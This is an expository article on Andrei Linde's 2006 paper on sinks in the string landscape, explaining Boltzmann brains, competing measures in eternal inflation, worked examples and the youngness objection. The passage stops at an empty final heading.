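# Linde's "Sinks in the landscape" and the Boltzmann brain problem

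## Boltzmann brains and the paradox Linde set out to answer

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that a rare thermal or quantum fluctuation assembles in nearly empty space, complete with false memories. An ordinary observer evolves in the aftermath of a hot big bang. Some cosmological theories imply that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and by 2006 several physicists had used this as an argument against eternal inflation. In November of that year, Andrei Linde replied in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, where he counted observers in three ways. In two of them, ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains only if empty space decays fast enough into "sinks", regions from which nothing returns. In the third, which gives fast-growing regions more weight because they create more volume, ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann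 brains by an enormous margin with or without sinks.

### Vacua, bubbles and sinks

Physicists use "vacuum" for a stable or long-lived lowest-energy state of the fields. Such a state can have nonzero energy, and ours apparently does. Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is a small, constant energy density in empty space, the cosmological constant. As Janssen explains in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026), doubling the volume of a box of gas halves the density of the gas but leaves the vacuum energy per cubic metre unchanged. The density of vacuum energy is already about three times that of matter. According to De Simone, Guth and colleagues in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008), vacuum energy will be practically all there is in another ten billion years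 or so.

Space in a vacuum with positive energy, called a de Sitter vacuum, expands exponentially at a fixed rate $H$. In ours, distances will eventually grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 16 billion years. The expansion surrounds every observer with a horizon at a distance of about $1/H$, in units where the speed of light is 1, and nothing that happens beyond it can ever reach them. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that an observer inside such a horizon would detect thermal radiation with temperature $T = H/2\pi$. For our vacuum, this temperature is $2.3 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin, and the paradox depends on its being above zero.

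De Sitter vacua can also decay. In quantum mechanics, a system can tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which is how a helium nucleus escapes from a uranium atom. Fields can tunnel too. A small bubble of a different vacuum appears at random, and its wall moves outward at nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the vacuum energy and the apparent constants of nature take new values. When gravity is included, fields can also tunnel to a vacuum of higher energy, though much more rarely.

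The bubbles consume all of the old vacuum only if they form fast enough to outpace its expansion. Let $\Gamma$ be the number of bubbles that form per unit volume per unit time. The old vacuum survives if $\Gamma \lesssim H^4$ (Freivogel, *Making predictions in the multiverse*, 2011). If fewer than about one bubble forms in a horizon-sized region during the time $1/H$, expansion makes new space faster than bubbles consume it. Inflation then ends in many places, some of which may become universes like ours, but it never ends everywhere, which is called eternal inflation. The condition is easy to meet because tunnelling rates are exponentially small.

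String theory seems to allow a huge number of vacua, often put at about $10^{500}$, known as the string landscape. Its main attraction is that it might explain why our vacuum energy is some 120 orders of magnitude below its natural size. In this explanation, a few of the many vacua have a tiny energy, eternal inflation produces them somewhere, and galaxies and observers can form only there. But the landscape also contains vacua of zero energy, which are stable, and vacua of negative energy, in which space collapses. Both kinds are called sinks, or terminal vacua, because de Sitter space that decays into them never becomes de Sitter space again.

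Eternal inflation makes probabilities hard to define because each observation occurs infinitely many times. The relative probability of two observations would normally be the ratio of how often each occurs, $N_A/N_B$, but when both numbers are infinite, the ratio depends on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when they are counted as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even when they are counted as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, even though both orders include every number. A measure is a rule that fixes the order, usually by counting up to a cutoff and then moving the cutoff outward. Janssen still listed the choice of measure as an unsolved problem in 2026.

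### Why a stable vacuum fills up with brains

If our vacuum never decays, a comoving volume (a region that stretches along with the expansion) contains a finite total number of ordinary observers, because they live only while there are stars to sustain them. After that, the region is dark and almost empty but still very slightly warm. Extremely rarely, a fluctuation produces a complex object, perhaps a brain whose neurons are firing in the pattern of a memory of life on Earth. De Simone and colleagues point out that the number of such brains grows roughly as the volume, $e^{3Ht}$, without limit. A low rate of brain formation therefore only delays the time when they outnumber ordinary observers.

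Estimates of the rate vary. In *The Lifetime of the Universe*, Page (2005) took a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, multiplied its energy by its duration, divided by Planck's constant and got about $10^{50}$, which gives a probability of around $e^{-10^{50}}$. Other formulas give far smaller probabilities. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) argues that the rate is zero because the de Sitter vacuum is a stationary state in which nothing actually happens. In 2006, Linde and his opponents all assumed a nonzero rate.

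The conflict with experience comes from what the theory predicts, not from normal observers being in the minority. De Simone and colleagues imagine a normal observer who is about to look at something. If the theory is right, there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains with exactly her memories and thoughts at that moment, and she can't tell from anything she knows that she isn't one of them. She should therefore expect her next observation to be incoherent, with no logical relation to the world she thought she knew. (A few brains will have a fluctuated solar system around them and see something sensible, but bare ones are much more common.) If she looks and the room is still there, that is evidence against the theory, as is every other orderly observation.

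The physicist Sean Carroll has put the difficulty another way, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) restates. Our reasons for believing any cosmology are memories of measurements and arguments. If a cosmology implies that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, it also implies that those memories are almost certainly false, which leaves us without good reason to believe it. Carroll calls this cognitive instability. Physicists therefore treat a surplus of Boltzmann brains as a mark against a theory or measure, rather than as evidence that they are Boltzmann brains themselves.

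### From a box of gas to a twenty-billion-year deadline

The modern argument began in 2002 and did not at first involve Boltzmann brains. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind considered only the region that one observer can exchange signals with, and treated it as a sealed box with a finite temperature and a finite entropy of about $10^{120}$. If a box of gas is left alone for long enough, all its molecules will eventually gather in one corner. By the same reasoning, the universe will fluctuate back to the start of inflation long after its heat death. The wait is about $\exp(S - S')$, where $S$ is the entropy of equilibrium and $S'$ is that of the fluctuation. The start of inflation has an entropy of only about $10^{10}$, so the wait is of order $\exp(10^{120})$.

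Dyson and two colleagues were troubled by how many other histories could lead to a habitable world, not by the wait. The matter we can see has an entropy of about $10^{100}$, which means that some $\exp(10^{100})$ microscopic states look just like our world. Only about $\exp(10^{10})$ of these descend from an inflationary beginning, and the rest come to look the same through a long series of unlikely accidents. Habitable worlds unlike ours are more numerous still. In one example, the cosmic background radiation is at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7, yet the chemical elements have their usual proportions, although the extra heat ought to have destroyed the fragile nuclei early on. Each such history is extremely improbable, but together they far outnumber the normal ones. The three concluded that we may not live in a world with a true cosmological constant.

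Two years later, in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, Albrecht and Sorbo connected this with an idea Ludwig Boltzmann had explored a century earlier, that the observed universe is a rare fluctuation out of equilibrium. Fluctuations that disturb equilibrium less are more likely, so a lone brain is far more likely to form than a galaxy. They referred to this problem as the "Boltzmann's brain paradox".

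Linde recalls that concern about the problem spread slowly, partly because there seemed to be $10^{10^{120}}$ years left to check it. Then in 2003 he, Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh and Sandip Trivedi found that de Sitter vacua in their string theory construction always decay before the recurrence time, $e^{S}$. Some physicists thought this solved the problem. But small fluctuations happen incomparably sooner than a full recurrence, so a vacuum could decay before the recurrence time and still fill with Boltzmann brains.

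Page made the problem more urgent by taking the growth of volume into account. In 2005 he supposed that the universe ends at a definite time, and asked when fluctuations would have produced more observations than the whole of human history. With exponential expansion, this took about $10^{60}$ years. But an unstable vacuum decays at a certain rate rather than at a fixed time, and some of it always survives longer than expected. Page considered this case in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006) and got a much shorter limit.

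A point in space survives until time $t$ only if no bubble has formed anywhere in its past light cone. If bubbles form at a rate $A$ per unit of spacetime volume, the chance of that is $e^{-AV_4}$, where $V_4$ is the spacetime volume of the cone. In de Sitter space $V_4$ eventually grows by $4\pi/3H^3$ per unit of time, so survival falls off as $\exp(-4\pi A t/3H^3)$. The volume of space meanwhile grows as $\exp(3Ht)$. Multiply the two and integrate over all future time, and the total is finite only if

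$$A > \frac{9}{4\pi}H^4 .$$

Below that rate, the expected surviving spacetime volume is infinite, and a single comoving volume is expected to contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains but only a finite number of ordinary observers. Page concluded that our vacuum must decay faster. With the slowest expansion allowed by the data of the time, he put the half-life of our universe at less than 19 billion years from now. With the central values, he put it at less than about 16 billion. The universe would also have had at least a 4 per cent chance of decaying before today.

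Page acknowledged several weaknesses in his argument. String theory predicts with confidence only that the vacuum decays within the recurrence time, which permits lifetimes enormously longer than his argument allows. The requirement that observers exist does not force a vacuum to decay so fast, and one slow-decaying vacuum elsewhere in the multiverse might produce enough Boltzmann brains to vastly outnumber ordinary observers everywhere. The vacuum energy might not be constant. Comoving volume might be the wrong unit in an infinite universe, and if any part of our universe can tunnel back to inflation, a single comoving volume will hold infinitely many ordinary observers as well. Page proposed stopping the count before such tunneling occurs, but he called this ad hoc.

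### Bousso and Freivogel against the global view

In the same month Bousso and Freivogel, in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, turned Page's deadline into an argument about what cosmology should describe. It rests on four premises:

1. Brains form at some nonzero rate in any long-lived de Sitter vacuum that has room for them, because de Sitter space is thermal.
2. If a vacuum decays more slowly than it expands, its undecayed volume grows without limit.
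3. A global description, which covers all of space at once, counts the observers in all of that volume.
4. We are typical, and should reason as if someone had drawn us at random from among the observers.

Together these assumptions imply that we are Boltzmann brains, which the order around us contradicts. One way out is to suppose that no vacuum fit for observers inflates eternally, so that all of them decay as fast as Page proposed. Bousso and Freivogel thought this would be shocking. In one toy model of the landscape, our vacuum had a lifetime of order $\exp(10^{10})$. For it to decay fast enough, the upper exponent would have to fall from 10 to 3, which no realistic version of the model could achieve while still explaining the small cosmological constant. Bousso and Freivogel instead gave up the global description, keeping typicality and the thermal production of brains.

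They had a reason for this choice unrelated to Boltzmann brains. In a global account of an evaporating black hole, the same quantum information seems to be both inside the hole and in the radiation outside, which quantum mechanics forbids. The contradiction disappears if physics only has to describe what a single observer can see, since no observer sees both copies. They proposed the same restriction for the universe. Their argument about measures is less secure. They showed the clash in detail for one global measure, due to Jaume Garriga and colleagues, and wrote that they expected the same difficulty for the others but could not prove it.

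In their local alternative the universe consists of one causal diamond, the region that can both receive signals from a given worldline and send signals to it. Bousso, in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, had already supplied a matching measure, which asks how likely the worldline is to enter each vacuum. In our vacuum the diamond is the inside of the horizon. It does not grow, so at any time it holds a finite number of observers. Brains still turn up in it eventually, as the miraculous worlds did in the sealed box of 2002, and the local view therefore still needs the vacuum to decay. It needs this much less urgently. The first brain appears after a time of order

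$$t_{BB} \sim \exp(ER),$$

where $E$ is the energy of the brain and $R$ the radius of the horizon, and the vacuum has only to decay before then.

On the global view, the vacuum can be eliminated only within a time of order $R$, about ten billion years, because space then expands too fast for any bubble to overtake all of it. On the local view, a single bubble can fill a causal diamond however late it forms. For a one-kilogram brain in our vacuum, $ER$ is between $10^{68}$ and $10^{69}$. The local deadline for decay is the exponential of that number, which is so large that the choice between years and seconds makes no practical difference. The condition must hold in every vacuum that can contain a brain, including hotter ones with smaller horizons. For a 100-kilogram observer inside a horizon of one-metre radius, Bousso and Freivogel put the exponent at $10^{45}$. They found it plausible,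 but not obvious, that every vacuum in the landscape decays in time.

Linde did not dispute the worry about Boltzmann brains, but he doubted that only the local view could deal with it, and the appeal to black holes and horizons did not persuade him. He asked whether "all good prescriptions predict Boltzmann brains all the way down" if the only prescription that avoided them was a bad one.

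## Linde's three ways of counting observers, and where the sinks matter

Linde answered Bousso and Freivogel by writing three measures as sets of equations that are identical except for one term. His model has two de Sitter vacua and a sink. Vacuum 1 has low energy, like ours, and vacuum 2 has high energy. Space in vacuum 2 can tunnel down to vacuum 1. Space in vacuum 1 can fall into the sink or, much more rarely, tunnel back up to vacuum 2.

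Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the amounts of space in the two vacua. Let $\Gamma_{21}$ be the rate at which vacuum 2 decays to vacuum 1, $\Gamma_{12}$ the rate of the reverse jump, and $\Gamma_{1s}$ the rate at which vacuum 1 decays to the sink. Then

$$\dot P_1 = -P_1(\Gamma_{1s}+\Gamma_{12}) + P_2\,\Gamma_{21} + g_1P_1 ,$$

$$\dot P_2 = -P_2\,\Gamma_{21} + P_1\,\Gamma_{12} + g_2P_2 ,$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Each vacuum loses the space that tunnels out, gains the space that tunnels in, and grows by expansion at the rate $g$. Linde was one of five physicists who had used these equations earlier in 2006, without the growth term, in a paper on how vacua decay (Ceresole, Dall'Agata and colleagues, in *Domain walls, near-BPS bubbles and probabilities in the landscape*). The growth term is what separates the measures:

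- In the comoving measure, $g_1=g_2=0$. The count follows a fixed set of points and ignores the new volume that expansion creates.
- In the scale-factor cutoff measure, which Linde called "pseudo-comoving", $g_1=g_2=3$. The unit of time is the local $1/H$, during which every length grows by a factor of $e$ and every volume by $e^3$, so both vacua expand at the same rate.
- In the proper-time measure, Linde's "standard" one, $g_1=3H_1$ and $g_2=3H_2$. Clocks run normally everywhere, and vacuum 2 expands faster because its $H$ is larger.

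### New space and old space

Ordinary observers live only for a limited period after a bubble forms, so their number depends on how fast new vacuum-1 space appears, which is the incoming probability current $P_2\Gamma_{21}$. Old space adds nothing to it. Brains can form at any later time, so their number depends on the total volume of vacuum 1, old and new. If $\Gamma_{1B}$ is the rate of brain formation and $Q_1$ and $Q_{BB}$ are running totals, then

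$$\dot Q_1 = P_2\,\Gamma_{21}, \qquad \dot Q_{BB} = P_1\,\Gamma_{1B} .$$

The equations for $P_1$ and $P_2$ need no extra term for brains, because a brain appears and vanishes without changing the vacuum around it. (Linde allowed for an exception if the brains are aggressive and run experiments that trigger vacuum decay.)

The ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers, $Q_{BB}/Q_1$, is thus $\Gamma_{1B}$ times the stock of vacuum-1 space divided by the inflow of new vacuum-1 space. The measures differ only in how large they make the stock relative to the inflow.

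This leaves out the number of ordinary observers in a new bubble, which could be very small. De Simone and colleagues explain that this number hardly matters, because even the highest estimate of the brain rate they consider is about $e^{-10^{16}}$. They therefore treat any factor between $e^{-10^{14}}$ and $e^{10^{14}}$ as roughly one. That range includes even a pessimistic estimate of $10^{-1000}$ per Hubble time ($1/H$) for the probability that life evolves in a region the size of our observable universe.

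### The comoving measure and the start of the universe

Suppose first that all space starts in vacuum 2. Vacuum 1 is empty at the beginning, and it is empty again at the end, because every point eventually falls into the sink. Whatever enters vacuum 1 must therefore also leave it, and space leaves at the rate $P_1(\Gamma_{1s}+\Gamma_{12})$. This gives

$$\frac{Q_{BB}}{Q_1} = \frac{\Gamma_{1B}}{\Gamma_{1s}+\Gamma_{12}} .$$

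Ordinary observers outnumber brains if $\Gamma_{1B}$ is much smaller than $\Gamma_{1s}+\Gamma_{12}$, because a point then usually leaves vacuum 1 before a brain forms there. The sentence after this formula in Linde's paper states the inequality backwards.

Now suppose that all space starts in vacuum 1. This time it is vacuum 2 that starts and ends empty, so everything that falls from it must first have jumped up from vacuum 1, at the rate $P_1\Gamma_{12}$. The ratio becomes

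$$\frac{Q_{BB}}{Q_1} = \frac{\Gamma_{1B}}{\Gamma_{12}} ,$$

and the sink has dropped out. A fast sink leaves less time for brains to form, but it leaves less time for upward jumps in the same proportion, and without an upward jump no new bubble of vacuum 1 ever appears. Linde and his opponents all assumed that upward jumps are much rarer than brains. On that assumption, a universe that starts low contains mostly brains, however fast the sink.

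Bousso had already found this dependence on the starting point by drawing a tree of all the decays possible along a single worldline, and Linde's equations reproduce his results without using black holes or horizons. The dependence comes from the sinks, because in a landscape without them a worldline moves between vacua forever and its starting point stops mattering. Aguirre, Gratton and Johnson describe Bousso's method in the same way in *Hurdles for Recent Measures in Eternal Inflation* (2006).

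The comoving measure therefore needs a theory of how the universe began, and there were two well-known candidates. In the Hartle-Hawking account, the probability that a universe appears with vacuum energy $V$ goes as $\exp(24\pi^2/V)$ in Planck units, which overwhelmingly favours the lowest positive energy. Boltzmann brains then outnumber ordinary observers even if decay into every sink is fast. The tunnelling account reverses the sign in the exponent, so the highest energy is the most likely. This gives ordinary observers a much better chance, but a worldline that starts at high energy may still fall towards a low-energy vacuum that decays slowly, and brains will form there. Every low-energy vacuum therefore has to decay quickly. Linde also raised a third possibility, that small universes shaped like a three-dimensional doughnut might appear with almost equal ease at any energy, in which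 case one would have to average over all the starting points.

Bousso did not regard this dependence on initial conditions as a defect. He saw no reason to demand in advance that the result be independent of them, and treated them as a separate problem. Linde agreed that the dependence didn't disqualify the measure. His deeper objection was that it ignores most of the universe. In *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation* (Linde 2007), he argued that we can't identify ourselves with any of the original points, because the particles in our bodies did not exist before inflation. In most models, any two people on Earth trace back to places that were less than a Planck length apart when inflation began, too close for any known physics to tell apart.

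### Wide and narrow sinks

Linde illustrates the effect of counting new volume by colouring one de Sitter vacuum black, the other white, and the sinks red. Without sinks, the universe settles to a constant shade of grey. With sinks, it turns almost entirely red, but the black and white regions keep growing in absolute size because inflation is eternal.

For this reason, nearly everyone who lives before a late cutoff lives shortly before it, and the starting point no longer matters. Only the long-run proportions do. Under the scale-factor cutoff the ratio $p = P_2/P_1$ settles to a constant that satisfies

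$$\Gamma_{21}\,p^2 - (\Gamma_{1s}+\Gamma_{12}-\Gamma_{21})\,p - \Gamma_{12} = 0 .$$

The growth rate cancels because it is the same in both vacua. The number of brains per ordinary observer is $\Gamma_{1B}/(p\,\Gamma_{21})$, and $p$ depends on which vacuum decays faster.

If $\Gamma_{1s} \gg \Gamma_{21}$, Linde calls the sink wide. Then $p \approx \Gamma_{1s}/\Gamma_{21}$, most de Sitter space is in the high vacuum, and

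$$\frac{Q_{BB}}{Q_1} \approx \frac{\Gamma_{1B}}{\Gamma_{1s}} .$$

If $\Gamma_{1s} \ll \Gamma_{21}$, the sink is narrow. Then $p \approx \Gamma_{12}/\Gamma_{21}$, just as if there were no sink at all, and the upward and downward currents nearly balance. Linde wrote out the brain ratio only for the wide case, but his equations also give the narrow one:

$$\frac{Q_{BB}}{Q_1} \approx \frac{\Gamma_{1B}}{\Gamma_{12}} .$$

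Linde pointed out that a sink upsets the balance only if $\Gamma_{1s}$, the rate at which vacuum 1 loses space to it, exceeds $\Gamma_{21}$. It is not enough for vacuum 1 to lose more space to the sink than to upward jumps ($\Gamma_{1s} > \Gamma_{12}$), because $\Gamma_{21}$ is far larger than $\Gamma_{12}$.

### The proper-time measure

With $g_1=3H_1$ and $g_2=3H_2$ the growth rates no longer cancel. Provided that the difference between them is much larger than any of the decay rates, $p$ is about $3(H_2-H_1)/\Gamma_{21}$, and

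$$\frac{Q_{BB}}{Q_1} \approx \frac{\Gamma_{1B}}{3(H_2-H_1)} .$$

Vacuum 2 now expands so fast that its decay supplies nearly all the volume of vacuum 1. A single patch of vacuum 1 grows only as $e^{3H_1t}$, but the total volume of vacuum 1 grows as $e^{3H_2t}$. Old patches are therefore always a tiny fraction of the total, and almost no space is old enough to have produced a Boltzmann brain.

Linde took $\Gamma_{1B}$ to be about $10^{-10^{50}}$. Even if the denominator is as small as $10^{-60}$, the value of $H$ for our own vacuum in Planck units, dividing by it only adds 60 to an exponent of $-10^{50}$. The sinks and the starting point do not affect the result. The result is the same in a larger landscape, because the fastest-growing vacua feed all the others. This gave Linde a counterexample to Bousso and Freivogel's expectation that every global measure would fail. However, the same surplus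 of new regions leads to the youngness paradox, the prediction that we should live much earlier in cosmic history than we do.

### A worked example

The differences are easier to see in an example with $\Gamma_{21}=10^{-6}$, $\Gamma_{12}=10^{-20}$, $\Gamma_{1B}=10^{-12}$ and $3(H_2-H_1)=0.3$, where only vacuum 1 decays to the sink. These rates are far larger than realistic ones, and the calculation omits the factors of $H$ that convert one clock into another, as Linde did. The table gives the number of brains per ordinary observer for three sinks.

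| $\Gamma_{1s}$ | Comoving, starting high | Comoving, starting low | Scale-factor cutoff | Proper time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{8}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{8}$ | $10^{8}$ | $3\times10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-15}$ | $10^{3}$ | $10^{8}$ | $10^{8}$ | $3\times10^{-12}$ |

In the middle row, vacuum 1 decays to the sink a thousand times faster than it produces brains. A point that falls into vacuum 1 will almost certainly reach the sink before a brain forms, and the comoving measure with a high start gives one brain per thousand ordinary observers. But under the scale-factor cutoff, brains outnumber ordinary observers by a hundred million to one.

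This happens because vacuum 2 decays a thousand times faster than vacuum 1. If all space starts in vacuum 2, after about 32 million units of time only $10^{-14}$ of the original points are still in vacuum 2, while 97 per cent are in vacuum 1. Both vacua expand at the same rate, so these are also their shares of the volume. From then on, only upward jumps replenish vacuum 2, and every new bubble of vacuum 1 depends on one. Brains form at a rate of $10^{-12}$ and upward jumps happen at a rate of $10^{-20}$, which gives the ratio of $10^8$. The comoving measure gives a different answer because nearly all the falls into vacuum 1 happened in the first few million units of time. Under the cutoff, volume grows by a factor of $e^3$ per unit of time, so those early observers are a negligible fraction of the total.

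In every row, the scale-factor cutoff gives the same result as the comoving measure does when starting in the vacuum that decays more slowly. Other pairs of measures also agree for particular starting points. According to *Phenomenology of the Watcher measure in the Bousso-Polchinski landscape* (2013), Bousso showed that his local measure agrees with a global one based on light cones only if the worldline starts in the dominant vacuum, the one that fills most of the volume at late times. Bousso and Yang also matched a local measure to a global one in *Landscape Predictions from Cosmological Vacuum Selection* (2007). They remarked that the special starting point they needed would have no motivation from the local point of view.

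The result in the middle row also depends partly on there being only two vacua. De Simone, Linde and colleagues later added a third, which decays much more slowly than the others and keeps replenishing vacuum 2 by upward jumps. The number of brains in vacuum 1 per ordinary observer then falls back to $\Gamma_{1B}/\Gamma_{1s}$, or $10^{-3}$ in the middle row, even though the sink is narrow. But the added vacuum holds most of the volume and may produce brains too. Its physics must either rule them out or produce them more slowly than upward jumps, and the second condition is very demanding.

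### Clocks in between

Linde also considered a family of clocks for which the growth term is $3H^{\beta}P$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the scale-factor cutoff, and $\beta=1$ gives proper time. For any $\beta$ above zero, the high vacuum grows faster, and even a small advantage eventually decides the outcome. Linde concluded that Boltzmann brains are a problem only if $\beta$ is much smaller than $\Gamma_{1B}$, which is about $10^{-10^{50}}$.

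That threshold is too low for a narrow sink. By the equations above, Boltzmann brains already dominate once the extra growth, $3(H_2^{\beta}-H_1^{\beta})$, falls below about $\Gamma_{21}$, because vacuum 2 then loses space faster than its extra growth can replace it. But as long as $\Gamma_{21}$ is exponentially small, the range of $\beta$ in which brains dominate is also exponentially small.

In 2007 Linde wrote that he knew of no physical interpretation for any value of $\beta$ other than 0 and 1. If only those two values describe real clocks, the scale-factor cutoff, which has a potential Boltzmann brain problem, has just one alternative that avoids it.

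### The cosmological constant

Linde still had to check that the proper-time measure, which avoids the Boltzmann brain problem, did not undermine the landscape's explanation of the tiny cosmological constant. That explanation requires all vacuum energies in the narrow range where galaxies can form to be about equally probable. In *Probabilities in the Bousso-Polchinski multiverse*, Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin used a different measure and found that probabilities varied wildly from one vacuum to the next. In their simple model of the landscape, a set of whole numbers, called fluxes, fixes the energy of each vacuum. They noted that a huge number of vacua in the habitable range might even out these differences.

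In the proper-time measure, the probability of a low-energy vacuum is proportional to the rate at which the highest-energy vacua decay into it, usually through a chain of steps. Linde argued that this rate can't depend on where in the habitable range of vacuum energies the chain ends. To produce ordinary matter, the last jump must start from an energy above roughly $10^{-70}$ in Planck units, 50 orders of magnitude higher than the habitable range.

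The rates could still vary from vacuum to vacuum for other reasons, and Linde estimated that in a landscape of $10^{500}$ vacua they range from about 1 down to $\exp(-10^{74})$. If the vacua are sorted by exponent into $10^{74}$ bins and spread evenly among them, each bin holds about $10^{426}$. Even if only one in $10^{120}$ of these has a habitable energy, $10^{306}$ remain in each bin, more than enough for a smooth distribution. Since the argument depends mainly on the number of vacua, he suggested that the anthropic explanation might hold under almost any measure. He thought this plausible but "not water-tight", because it relies on assumptions such as the even spread.

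Clifton, Shenker and Sivanandam (2007), in *Volume Weighted Measures of Eternal Inflation in the Bousso-Polchinski Landscape*, tested the idea in the same kind of model, with 500 fluxes and a measure that gives more weight to fast-growing regions. The measure concentrated nearly all the probability on a fraction of about $10^{-23}$ of the habitable vacua, but that fraction still contained some $10^{466}$ vacua, enough for a smooth distribution. Other predictions did depend on the measure. Their measure favoured vacua with one flux about ten times larger than the rest, whereas Bousso and Yang's local measure favoured vacua in which no flux stands out. They also left out the period of slow inflation that a habitable bubble needs, and warned that the volume it produces could outweigh the effects they had calculated.

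## The youngness objection and the return to fast vacuum decay

Boltzmann brains are rare in the proper-time measure because old patches of space are always a tiny fraction of the total. But our own patch is old too, since our bubble formed some 13.7 billion years before the observations that cosmologists want to explain. During that time, the fastest-growing vacuum kept producing newer bubbles at an enormous rate. Linde's ratio of brains to ordinary observers does not include this delay, because he counted ordinary observers at the moment their bubble formed.

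### Observers by age

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, worked out what the delay costs. Let $H_{\rm big}$ be the expansion rate of the fastest-growing vacuum. The number of bubbles like ours that form before time $t$ then grows as $n(t) = C\,e^{3H_{\rm big}t}$. Let $f(\tau)$ be the rate at which observations take place in one such bubble at age $\tau$. An observation at age $\tau$ falls within the cutoff only if its bubble formed before $t-\tau$, so

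$$\frac{dN}{d\tau} \propto f(\tau)\,n(t-\tau) \propto e^{3H_{\rm big}t}\,f(\tau)\,e^{-3H_{\rm big}\tau} .$$

The factor $e^{3H_{\rm big}t}$ is the same for every age and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} \propto f(\tau)\,e^{-3H_{\rm big}\tau} .$$

The function $f$ presumably has a broad peak at around 10 billion years, after galaxies form and before the stars run out of fuel, but the exponential overwhelms it. In the string landscape $1/H_{\rm big}$ should be about the Planck time, $5\times10^{-44}$ seconds, and 700 million years contain about $4\times10^{59}$ Planck times. So for every observer who lives 13.7 billion years after the big bang, about $\exp(10^{60})$ live at 13 billion years. Even a one-minute difference in age changes the number of observers by a factor of more than $\exp(10^{45})$.

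This derivation treats each bubble as a patch of fixed size, but a real bubble has a moving wall and an infinite interior. Bousso and colleagues repeated the calculation with the correct geometry and got the same function of age, multiplied by a separate function of position.

Nobody observes the age of the universe directly, so they also calculated the temperature of the cosmic background radiation that a typical observer should measure. Suppose no observers exist until the universe is 10 billion years old. The average temperature at that age was 3.3 K, and it varies from place to place by about one part in 100,000. Nearly all observers live at the start of the allowed period, so they should measure almost exactly 3.3 K. An observer could measure our 2.7 K by living later, when the universe has cooled, or by living early in an extremely cold spot. The cold spot is far more likely, because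 extending their formula that far gives it a probability of roughly $\exp(-3\times10^{8})$, while waiting reduces the probability by a factor of more than $\exp(10^{60})$. If observers can exist earlier than 10 billion years, the predicted temperature is even higher.

If there is no earliest age for observers, the proper-time measure predicts that typical observers are fluctuations in the hot, dense early universe, which Bousso and colleagues called "Boltzmann babies". The measure reduces the weight of observers who take 13.7 billion years to evolve by a factor of about $\exp(2\times10^{61})$, and even the lower estimates of the chance that a brain forms by fluctuation in hot matter are much larger than $\exp(-2\times10^{61})$. So although the measure avoids a surplus of freak observers in the distant future, it predicts a surplus in the early universe.

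### Linde's replies

Linde had anticipated the objection in the sinks paper. He answered it by counting the current of new space at a fixed physical stage, such as the end of inflation, instead of comparing volumes of different ages at one time. He compared the two methods to two measures of a growing population. The average age of people alive today is well below half the life expectancy because so many of them were born recently. Both numbers are correct, but only life expectancy measures how long people live.

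Bousso and colleagues thought this avoided the question. If the measure applies only up to reheating, when inflation ends and its energy turns into hot matter, it gives no probability for the temperature that an observer will measure later. It also cannot weight vacua by the number of observers they contain, as the anthropic explanation of the cosmological constant requires. Even before reheating, the problem remains. A bubble that inflates for a shorter time reheats sooner, so the measure gives it enormously more weight. Short inflation leaves space strongly curved, but ours is very nearly flat.

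In May 2007 Linde changed the measure itself. He considered a high-energy vacuum that can decay along two routes, each with its own period of slow inflation. In the long run the volumes at the end of both routes grow at the same rate, but the shorter route starts first and keeps its head start forever. If the difference in duration is $\Delta t$, the head start multiplies the ratio of volumes by $e^{3H_{\rm big}\Delta t}$. Linde proposed to restart the clock for each outcome when its growth becomes stationary, that is, when it settles to the common rate. The extra factor then disappears:

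$$\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \frac{\Gamma_1\,e^{3N_1}}{\Gamma_2\,e^{3N_2}} ,$$

where $\Gamma_i$ is the rate of decay along route $i$ and $e^{3N_i}$ is the growth in volume during slow inflation. The same rule removes the preference for high temperatures. Linde admitted that in a landscape with many vacua it might be hard to say when growth becomes stationary, and that a small error in the time would produce a very large error in the probabilities.

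Bousso and colleagues tried to turn the idea into a general rule. They needed a delay $\Delta t$ for every possible observation, and they tested four definitions:

- The time the universe takes to cool to the observed temperature on average. This would work if the temperature were perfectly uniform. But someone who finds a cold spot early gets the same bonus as someone who has really waited, and the measure then favours the lowest possible temperature.
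- The expected time of the first such observation. Imagine that a man in a penguin suit measures the spin of an electron. The first result of either kind is due before the first "up" and before the first "down", so "up or down" gets a smaller bonus than each result alone. The probabilities of the two results then add up to more than the probability of getting one or the other.
- The time at which the number of such observations settles to the common growth rate, which is close to Linde's own wording. This comes out nearly the same for every temperature, because early cold and hot spots dominate all the counts, so the correction changes nothing.
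- The time since the observer's worldline entered the bubble. This removes the advantage of youth completely. It also removes any penalty for living very late, and infinitely many Boltzmann brains return.

They did not claim that a satisfactory definition was impossible. But the fourth attempt shows how hard it is to find one, since the penalty on age that makes us improbable also suppresses late Boltzmann brains.

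### The stationary measure

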